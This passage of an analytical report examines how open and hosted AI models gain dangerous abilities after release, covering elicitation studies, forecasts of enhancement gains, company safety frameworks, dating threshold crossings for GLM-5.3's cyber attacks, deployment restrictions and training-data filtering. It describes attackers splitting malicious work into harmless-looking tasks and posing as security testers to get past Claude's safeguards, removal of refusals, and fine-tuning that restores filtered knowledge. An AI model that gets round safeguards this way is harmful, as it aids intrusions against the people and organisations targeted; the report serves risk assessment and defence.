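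An attacker could also try to restore missing knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the initial training data and roughly halved the amount of material from several other biology sources. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same reduction, so the filtering seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues suggest that more training on biology texts may therefore not bring quick gains, but they did not try it, and they list that omission among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

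In the study, the fine-tuned model was mostly below o3, and o3 was below the High threshold, but Wallace and colleagues do not say how far below. The gap in biology may have been small, since OpenAI had treated another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025. Without knowing the gap, we can't calculate how long the result should hold, even if we assume a rate for later gains.

An equally careful study of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 would have missed the gains from later training on R1's traces. A similar jump is less likely for gpt-oss because it had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning and could reason at length when OpenAI released it. Wallace and colleagues expected more training of this kind to improve specific abilities without dramatically changing general ability. Their results fit that expectation, but they cover only variations on a known method and don't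 measure how much the model would gain from a new one.

### Forecasting the gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos made an early attempt to forecast these gains for SaferAI, the organisation that later scored the companies' safety frameworks. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* estimated how quickly the total compute-equivalent gain had been growing, for use in risk assessments of open, stolen or leaked models. It counted only enhancements that used at most 10% of the original training compute and made the model at most 100 times as expensive to run.

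They began with gains from papers published between May 2020 and October 2023 and adjusted them to an imaginary "average task". For example, they put the gain from web browsing at 20 for answering questions but reduced it to 8 because browsing helps less with most other tasks. They then guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones. Toolformer, which lets a model use a calculator and other tools, had a gain of 7 by itself. Because it overlaps with browsing, they raised that gain to the power 0.3 before multiplying, so the total for tools rose only from 9 to $9\times7^{0.3}$, or about 16.

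They then combined the totals for five categories of enhancement. With the totals sorted from largest to smallest as $C_0$ to $C_4$, the overall gain is

$$G=C_0\times C_1^{M}\times C_2^{M^2}\times C_3^{M^3}\times C_4^{M^4}$$

The constant $M$ measures how well gains from different categories combine. If $M$ is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if it is 0, only the largest gain counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by judging which results looked about right. By October 2023, their totals for the five categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula combines these into an overall gain of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give more than 800 million.

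The best-fit line through their estimates rose tenfold a year. The table shows how this rate changes with $M$ and how long a margin of eight would last at each rate.

| Value of $M$ | Growth in total gain per year | Doubling time | Time until a margin of 8 runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 6.0 months | 18 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 11 months |
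| 0.8 | 40 times | 2.3 months | 7 months |

The slowest rate matches the invented example above. Even the range in the table leaves out most of the uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously. Many of their inputs were quick guesses, and the "average task" has no clear definition. They noted that people had been using more and more compute for enhancements, which made growth look faster than it would be with a fixed amount of compute. But they had also probably missed many techniques, and they expected the errors to roughly cancel out. In their table, the total for data enhancements jumps from 30 to 134, without explanation, with a technique they had assumed would add nothing to earlier ones. Without that jump, the overall gain would be less than half as large.

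A more basic problem is that their trend combines techniques from papers on different models, and some of these techniques work better on larger models. Returns probably diminish when the model is fixed, and a trend across models would hide this. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which implies that the gain from enhancements has a limit there. When METR kept GPT-4 fixed and improved the scaffold in 2024, the gain was small and uncertain, which also suggests that returns can diminish.

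The forecast could also be too low. It did not account for distillation, because that requires a substantially bigger teacher model, but distillation from R1 later produced large gains in the Llama models.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted researchers to try many combinations of enhancements on the same base model and to measure performance directly on tasks related to dangerous capabilities, without converting it into compute. Scher, writing on an online forum, explains why such sustained work on one model is rare. A flagship model stays current for only a few months, so researchers have little reason to keep improving it once a better or cheaper one is available. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years. Developers therefore have little evidence of how much old models gain from enhancements, which they need in order to choose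 a safety margin.

### What the rules say about later gains

Company frameworks and the law deal with gains after release mainly by requiring new assessments. Stelling and colleagues, then all at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Three of the criteria correspond closely to the later steps of the inability argument. They cover whether a company justifies its elicitation as strong enough to match likely attackers, whether it re-tests regularly, and whether it explains how its assessments allow for post-training enhancements. A score of 0% means the framework omits the matter, and 50% means the framework covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps.

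| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Regular re-testing | Allowance for enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 25% or less on all three.

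The companies scored highest on elicitation and lowest on enhancements, where none scored above 50%. A company could earn full marks for enhancements by stating how much margin it left for techniques that appear after the evaluation and justifying that margin with forecasts based on past progress. Stelling and colleagues also wanted the margin to reflect the kind of model, because reasoning models can often gain more from extra inference compute.

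Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which was the only framework to set the frequency of re-testing by both elapsed time and growth in training compute. Its assessments of what a model could do also took widely available enhancements into account. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic promises the regular Risk Reports on all its public models. A company can write such reports from old results, so they do not necessarily mean regular re-testing. Version 3 also adds a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI notes that Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious but achievable" but makes no hard commitment to meet them.

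OpenAI scored highest for elicitation, and the gpt-oss study is an example of what that can involve. But OpenAI received 0% for frequency because it promises in its framework to repeat evaluations as needed, not on a fixed schedule. The company can therefore re-test soon after an important new technique appears, when a fixed schedule might make it wait months, but outsiders can't tell when a re-test is overdue.

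Google DeepMind's framework leaves even more to the company's judgment. Under it, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and protections "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind had the highest score, 50%, on a related criterion about tracking changes in risk that come from outside the model. Most companies scored 10% or less, and Stelling and colleagues mention the falling cost of elicitation as one of the changes they fail to track.

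Microsoft makes the most direct promise about enhancements, which is to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to assess progress in techniques such as fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, re-tests every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold, whichever comes first. A rule based on performance can catch a sudden jump between scheduled tests, but only if someone measures performance often enough to notice it.

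Providers of models with systemic risk can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU's duty of continued assessment. Stelling and colleagues write that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The effect on re-testing depends on how a framework is worded, because a breach is much clearer when a company has promised to re-test every six months than when it has promised to re-test as needed.

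Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in companies' frameworks, but a company can do more or less than it has committed to. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

The frameworks have a larger gap for open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had neither published a framework nor signed the 2024 commitments that led the other companies to write theirs. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had signed the commitments but not published a framework. Most fine-tuning experiments in 2025 used DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models as the starting point or the teacher, so the promises to re-test did not cover some of the weights that people were most actively improving.

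Re-testing on a strict schedule gives a developer little control over weights it has already published. The results can inform defenders and help the developer choose a better safety margin for its next release, but protection for the current release has to come from the margin the developer chose before publishing it.

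## Why the moment of crossing is hard to identify

A developer that re-tests its models every few months learns how capable each one was on the test days, but it may still be unable to say when a model crossed a capability threshold, for four reasons. The threshold may be too vague to have an exact crossing point. Success may become more likely and cheaper in such small steps that tests can't identify the day of the crossing. A model may cross the threshold for one actor months before it does for another. And the decisive improvement may happen on a private machine.

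### Vague thresholds

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons. Suppose such a person has a 1% chance of succeeding alone, and a model's help raises it to 1.1%. Hardly anyone would call this significant, but nearly everyone would if the help raised the chance to 50%. There are 489 steps of a tenth of a percentage point between 1.1% and 50%, and no single step seems large enough to make the help significant.

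This is a version of the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But if we remove one grain 9,999 times, we have to call a single grain a heap. Some philosophers believe that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. On this view, a model would cross a vague threshold at a definite moment that no test could find. Others believe that for numbers in the middle, there is no fact about whether the grains make a heap, in which case there may be no exact moment to find.

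A common reply is that people can still draw a line by convention. Many countries set the voting age at 18, although people mature gradually. A developer can likewise decide that a model crosses the threshold when it solves 60 out of 100 fixed tasks with a given budget. The number is partly arbitrary, since a model that solves 59 is about as dangerous as one that solves 61, but it gives the crossing a precise meaning. A cautious developer would put the line near the low end of the vague range, so that every clearly dangerous model falls above it.

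A fixed line also stops a developer from reasoning as in the paradox, comparing each new setup only with the previous one and deciding every time that the change is too small to matter. After fifty such decisions, the model could be far more capable than the one the developer originally approved.

### Gradual changes in success and cost

Even an exact line doesn't give an exact date if the model approaches it slowly, because test scores have a margin of error. The uncertainty in the date is roughly

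$$\text{uncertainty in months}=\frac{\text{margin of error in points}}{\text{gain in points per month}}$$

In METR's experiment with GPT-4, about a year's worth of scaffold development raised the score by 8 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. At that rate, a model that scored exactly at the threshold could have crossed it about nine months earlier, or could still be about nine months away from crossing it. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many tasks.

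Many tests of long attacks also have few runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 out of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 out of 10. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if we knew the rate was 30%, we would still have to decide whether that counts as being able to carry out the attack. At that rate, a model would usually fail on a single attempt, but would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

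Cost changes just as smoothly. If an attempt costs $50 and the attacker can recognise success, the average cost of a success is $50 divided by the success rate. As the rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, 2% and 5%, the cost falls from $10,000 to $5,000, $2,500 and $1,000. There is no particular day when the attack goes from impossible to possible.

### Different dates for different actors

Effective capability depends on the actor and the budget, so the date of crossing does too. If $\theta$ is the threshold, the model crosses it for actor $a$ with budget $b$ at

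$$T(a,b)=\min\{t : C(M,a,b,t)\ge\theta\}$$

In the example above, someone with $10,000 can afford the attack once the success rate reaches 0.5%. Someone with $1,000 has to wait until the rate reaches 5%, which may take another year.

Access to models and hardware also varies. In a study earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox web browser to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of them. Anthropic let only vetted users use the model, so those users had this ability before the general public did.

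The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of about ten H100 processors. A student with one graphics card can't run the model at home but can rent access from a hosting company. A state agency can run it on its own machines, where no hosting company sees the requests. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, leading open models are much cheaper to run than the closed systems they match, so the same budget buys more attempts.

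### Improvements on private machines

Even a precise threshold doesn't help if nobody reports the result. In their article on the launch of GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen describe critics' concern that people who download a model can alter it or combine it with outside tools. The public record captures little of this work. The Hugging Face page that carries the model card counted 410,074 downloads in one month, probably by a much smaller number of users, because one user can download the weights many times. The page listed only three fine-tuned versions, and nothing public showed what other users were doing with the model.

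Attackers also have a reason to keep a successful setup secret, because defenders who learned of it could start fixing the flaws it exploits. A company that fine-tunes a model to test its own network may stay silent for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What a demonstration can date

Public demonstrations do put some limits on the date. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete a certain attack for $5,000. The events in this timeline are invented:

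| Date | Event | Do outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A developer publishes a model's weights | Yes |
| 10 April | A laboratory tries the attack 20 times and fails | Yes |
| 2 May | A programmer publishes a better scaffold for office work | Yes, but nobody tries it on attacks |
| 15 June | A criminal group carries out the attack with the May scaffold | No |
| 5 August | Another laboratory tries its own scaffold and fails | Yes |
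| 20 September | Researchers succeed with the May scaffold and publish the result | Yes |

The model crossed the threshold on 2 May, when the scaffold that made the attack possible became available to anyone with $5,000. Someone who follows the news might conclude that it crossed between 5 August and 20 September, but the September demonstration shows only that it had crossed by then.

Once the researchers explain their setup, we can move the latest possible crossing date from September back to May, when the scaffold came out. The weights and the task haven't changed, so if the scaffold works in September, it would also have worked in May. In general, a demonstration shows that a model crossed the threshold no later than the date when the last part of the successful setup became available.

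Failures don't give an earliest possible date for the crossing in the same way. The August test failed three months after the crossing because the laboratory had the wrong scaffold. The April test failed before the crossing, but observers couldn't have inferred this from the result. If a setup succeeds 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts will all fail 36% of the time. An untried setup might also have worked in April. The only certain earliest date for outsiders is 1 March, when they got the weights.

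Failures are still some evidence. A hundred independent failures with one setup make it unlikely that the setup succeeds more than 3% of the time. Failures by many skilled teams using many different setups make an early crossing less likely, but don't rule it out.

### GLM-5.3 from August to October 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections.

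In GLM-5.3's model card, Z.ai writes that the model's cybersecurity ability had developed "faster than we expected". The company tested the model on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks about exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks with two hours for each and 130 with six hours, while Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had solved 29 and 39. The best closed model in the comparison solved 293 with six hours per task, so by Z.ai's own account GLM-5.3 had improved greatly but was still far behind the leaders.

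In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the previous model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and placed it about four months behind the best US models.

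Other estimates of the lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These differences make a crossing hard to date, because whether a model is over a threshold can depend on which benchmarks are used to estimate its lag. Suppose a government sets its threshold at the level closed models first reached in March 2026. GLM-5.3 was released in mid-August. If it was four months behind, it matched the closed models of mid-April and would be over the threshold. If it was six to seven months behind, it matched those of mid-January to mid-February and would be under it.

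Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain the difference. On another of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, while earlier models such as GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 fully succeeded at none.

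Z.ai had also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and reported a score of 54.4, whereas Anthropic's result of 50 out of 410 is 12%. Both figures can be right because Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress and combines what the model achieved in three revisions of each task, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. If a developer had set its threshold at "50% on ExploitBench" without specifying how to score it, GLM-5.3 would be above the threshold under Z.ai's scoring and far below it under Anthropic's.

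According to Kumari, an Anthropic researcher working directly with GLM-5.3 spent less than an hour of attention over a day while the model found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack from them. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It produced an attack after eight hours of work, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention.

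Anthropic sells access to closed models and argues for controls on models like GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in presenting them as dangerous. But its overall findings are unlikely to be made up. CAISI's findings broadly matched them, and Z.ai, which takes the opposite view of open weights, had itself reported a large increase in ability.

Epoch AI's experiments, published on 30 October, used a more realistic task. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox using security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a prepared web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

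Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. But Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and the preparation of a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six successes. The $1,000 figure is therefore the cost of another attack once the preparation is complete, and someone starting with only $1,000 might not be able to complete it.

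Epoch spent around $100,000 on computing for similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Anthropic's $20.40 attack is consistent with this failure, because Anthropic's researchers had supplied two known flaws, while Epoch was trying to break into the current version of the browser.

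On the same day, Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) described tests by Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in publicly available code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code.

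A model that succeeds from memory can look more capable than it is on unfamiliar programs, and observers could even conclude that it has crossed a threshold when it hasn't. This is less of a problem for the Firefox result. Mozilla probably published the fixes for at least the later versions after Z.ai had released the weights, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

### When GLM-5.3 crossed

We can date the crossing fairly well for a narrow enough task, such as an attack on a current version of Firefox by someone with Epoch's skills and at least its budget. Outsiders could not have done this with GLM-5.3 before they got the weights in late August. Epoch used only information that was available when each Firefox version came out, so the crossing had happened by 17 September, even though the report appeared six weeks later. That leaves a window of about three weeks. If the model could also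 have attacked the version of Firefox that was current when outsiders got the weights, the crossing happened on the first day.

It is much harder to say whether GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold like the ones companies use. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires, among other things, attacks on "many" well-defended systems without human help. Six versions of one browser could count as six systems or as one. The model failed on Chrome, so it is unclear whether it could break into a second browser. More tests would show what it can do to Chrome, but someone would still have to decide how many systems count as "many".

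The Firefox result also shows how easily an attack could escape notice. Ament and colleagues sent their requests through hosting companies and met no refusals or safeguards from any of them, including Z.ai. They write that they did nothing to distinguish themselves from a real attacker, apart from presenting the task as a security exercise. A criminal group could have done the same work in secret during the roughly nine weeks between the planned release of the weights and Epoch's report. Whether GLM-5.3 has actually caused harm, and what kind, is a separate question that remains disputed.

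The evidence suggests that the model already had the ability at release and that it was only discovered later. Ament and colleagues designed their setup to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and their summary mentions no fine-tuning and no technique invented after August. Anthropic had already run a similar study with Mythos Preview. Testers with the same budget could therefore probably have found the ability on the day of release by trying the model on the version of Firefox then in use. They would also have had a reason to look, since Z.ai had announced at launch that the model was good at exploiting flaws.

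The moment of crossing also depends on how much an attacker can spend on preparation. Someone with $1,000 could not have paid for Epoch's environment and preliminary tests. If another group built a comparable setup and gave it away, that person would be able to attack Firefox only then. The setup may also become less effective over time. Attacks on the most recent versions needed an additional, undisclosed flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack.

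GLM-5.2 may be a better candidate for a late gain. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model and attributes all the improvement to post-training, which in two months raised the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours from 29 to 105. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so an outsider with similar data and computing power could perhaps have made a similar improvement. It is unclear whether anyone but Z.ai had the means, because the model card doesn't give the amount of computing power used in the training.

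### Abrupt crossings

Some changes may be sudden enough to date. According to an argument that circulated online in 2026, an ability can appear suddenly when a slowly growing skill reaches the point where people can rely on it, and dangerous abilities may appear in the same way. The main example is coding agents. Claude 3.7, from February 2025, was somewhat useful to programmers. Opus 4.5, from November, seemed to transform their work, although it was only an ordinary improvement on the models just before it.

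Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles its chance of finishing a 20-step task, from 36% to 82%.

The argument's chess example is weaker. It describes chess programs as improving by a steady 50 Elo points a year, yet going in ten years from losing 90% of games against a grandmaster to winning 90%. In the Elo system, a player who is $D$ points stronger than the opponent has an expected score of

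$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A score of 90% requires a lead of about 382 points, so the programs had to gain about 764 points to go from 10% to 90%. At 50 points a year, this would take about fifteen years. Even midway, a year's progress would raise a program's expected score only from 50% to 57%. A tester would have trouble choosing the year in which the change happened, even though it looks sudden on a chart of forty years.

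Coding agents changed faster, but even in that argument the change could take nine months, and the comparison is between different models, not one fixed set of weights. An agent's usefulness can also change abruptly at a time when no model is released. Suppose a programming task takes a person 60 minutes. An agent succeeds at it 40% of the time, and the person needs 30 minutes to check its work. If the agent fails, the person does the task from the beginning. Using the agent then takes 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes on average, which is longer than working without it. Later, a colleague writes a test that cuts the checking to 6 minutes, and the average drops to 42 minutes. The agent is now worth using in that office, but not in one without such a test, even though the model may have been public for a year.

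What people can get a released model to do sometimes improves abruptly. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, people could use its reasoning traces to raise an old Llama model's score on competition mathematics from 10% to 50%. If a threshold had been set at 30%, we could say that most people outside DeepSeek became able to cross it around that month. But DeepSeek had the traces first and could have made the same improvement earlier.

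The objection is therefore right about jumps that come from a single published method. It applies less well to an attack that becomes practical because someone privately writes a better scaffold or a faster way to check results. The change in coding agents was easy to notice because programmers used them openly and talked about it, but an attacker whose agent suddenly starts to work has good reason to keep it secret.

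## What can be undone after release

When a released model turns out to be dangerous, a developer that hosts it can withdraw much of what it gave users, sometimes within hours. A developer that releases the weights publicly has to take nearly all its precautions before release.

### Restricting a hosted model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. Their framework is for hosted models only, and it offers the developer five kinds of restriction:

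- on users, by blocking some accounts or admitting only approved ones
- on frequency, for example by capping the number of prompts per hour
- on features, by filtering answers, shortening the input or switching off fine-tuning
- on uses, by banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from tools
- complete shutdown, from taking the model off the market to destroying it

Many of the restrictions a developer can place on a hosted model undo an enhancement. A cap on prompts cuts inference compute, and a shorter input makes it harder for a scaffold to keep track of a long task. A developer can therefore sometimes bring a model back under a threshold without withdrawing it. After sixteen months, the hypothetical model scored 52% with fine-tuning but only 44% without it. If its developer had hosted it, switching off fine-tuning would have put it back just below the 45% threshold.

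In one of the framework's fictional scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour after a long period of safe use. Under the old limit, scaffolds that ran the model as an agent had to stop several minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists later discover that opposition forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to have been looking for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers and adding controls, then lifts the limit again.

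Extra inference compute makes the model dangerous without any change to its weights. The company can take that compute away, but it learns of the problem from the news, after the harm has begun. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore want developers to decide in advance what will trigger a restriction, who can order it and what customers will use instead. They also want contracts to allow such restrictions, and some restrictions to start automatically where failures could spread too fast for people to respond.

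Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an actual response to misuse after release. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state built a scaffold around Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and used it to target about 30 organisations. The scaffold split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually, and the operators claimed to be testing security for legitimate firms. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation in mid-September 2025.

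Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Because Anthropic hosts Claude, it could cut off the attackers' access, but they could presumably connect their scaffold to another model. This description of events is Anthropic's own and leaves out how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed.

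CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a later case in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

### What a host can miss

Rare misuse is hard to find among ordinary requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. The filter would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with 95 malicious ones, so staff would review more than a hundred false alarms for each real case. Making the filter less sensitive would let more attacks through. At either setting, attackers who work slowly or spread their requests over many accounts would be harder to notice.

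False alarms also hinder legitimate users. According to CBS News, when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on Claude models wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack, and Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

A developer may also hesitate to use the controls it has. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days. Few customers could have depended on either by then. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models built into many other products. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could cost lives. A cautious company may also lose customers to less cautious competitors.

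All of this applies only if nobody else has the weights. In another of the framework's scenarios, someone leaks the weights of one company's best model, and attackers use the model to devise prompts that get past a second company's filters. The second company withdraws its own model completely because it fears the attackers could break into even the approved accounts. It then trains its defences against a copy of the leaked model and restores the service, but nobody can withdraw the leaked model.

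### Why published weights are different

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A site such as Hugging Face could delete a model's page, but anyone who already has the files can upload them elsewhere. People also merge, shrink and fine-tune published models. The developer has no complete list of the resulting models and can't see how people use them. Users can remove a model's built-in refusals, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for a term used for versions without refusals.

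Licences forbid some uses but do little to prevent them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A developer can sue a company that breaks its licence, but a criminal group has no reason to respect the licence, and the developer would have to find the group before suing it.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments' export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies, which rent access to large models to many users, could also watch for misuse much as the original developer would. So far this is mostly a possibility, since the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI did nothing to stop its attacks on Firefox. Monitoring by hosting companies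 also doesn't help with small models that run on one graphics card.

Later progress in safety doesn't improve old copies either. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects that by 2035 the safeguards on today's models will be trivial to bypass, while some of the abilities they restrict, especially in biology, will be just as deadly. A company hosting an old model can add new filters or retire it. If the weights are public, defenders instead have to protect everything the model might be used against.

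### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that can't repair a model after publishing it can try to publish one that is hard to make dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering the training data. They compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on risky topics in biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

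They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. The researchers also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of risky biology text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, typically failed within a few hundred. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

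The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier for s1, it would have cost about $70. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues concede that anyone who can run such an attack can easily run a longer one. They think good training data will be harder to get than computing time. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble.

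A search tool gets around the filter more easily. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models performed well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to filtering protected the models against more kinds of attack. But none of the defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That point is less reassuring if a later scaffold can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

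The same weakness may help explain why filtering seemed to make so little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had a web browser in its biology tests. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models itself, warns in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a capable model might also work out the missing facts from what it does know.

Developers have already filtered the training data of published biology models. The data for Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is unclear how much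 of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored.

Filtering training data probably works better for facts than for skills. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues expect it to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. But finding flaws in software draws heavily on ordinary programming ability, which a developer could hardly remove without making the model useless to programmers.

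### Making the knowledge harder to restore

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For a model trained with whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

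An attacker can train the missing subject back in, so the factor of 7,000 is an unreliable safety margin. Using it up through general progress alone would take $6\log_2 7000$, or about 77 months, if gains doubled every six months, as in the earlier example. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much training it takes to restore a subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the text, from the training data of a model with 1 billion weights. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

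This is far less than the 305 million tokens that failed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions. A model can probably learn to predict the typical wording of medical articles long before it knows much medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, their method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The model with 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. A method applied after training raised the requirement only to 150,000 tokens. The new method worked better on larger models, and only tripled the requirement for the smallest,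 which had 113 million weights. Even the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, so we can't tell whether the trend continues.

In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is still very little. DeepSeek used about 2,000 times as many to turn Llama into a reasoning model. The same repair will take even fewer tokens if someone invents a more efficient way to fine-tune or a newer model writes better training examples, and the developer can't add more resistance to weights it has already published.

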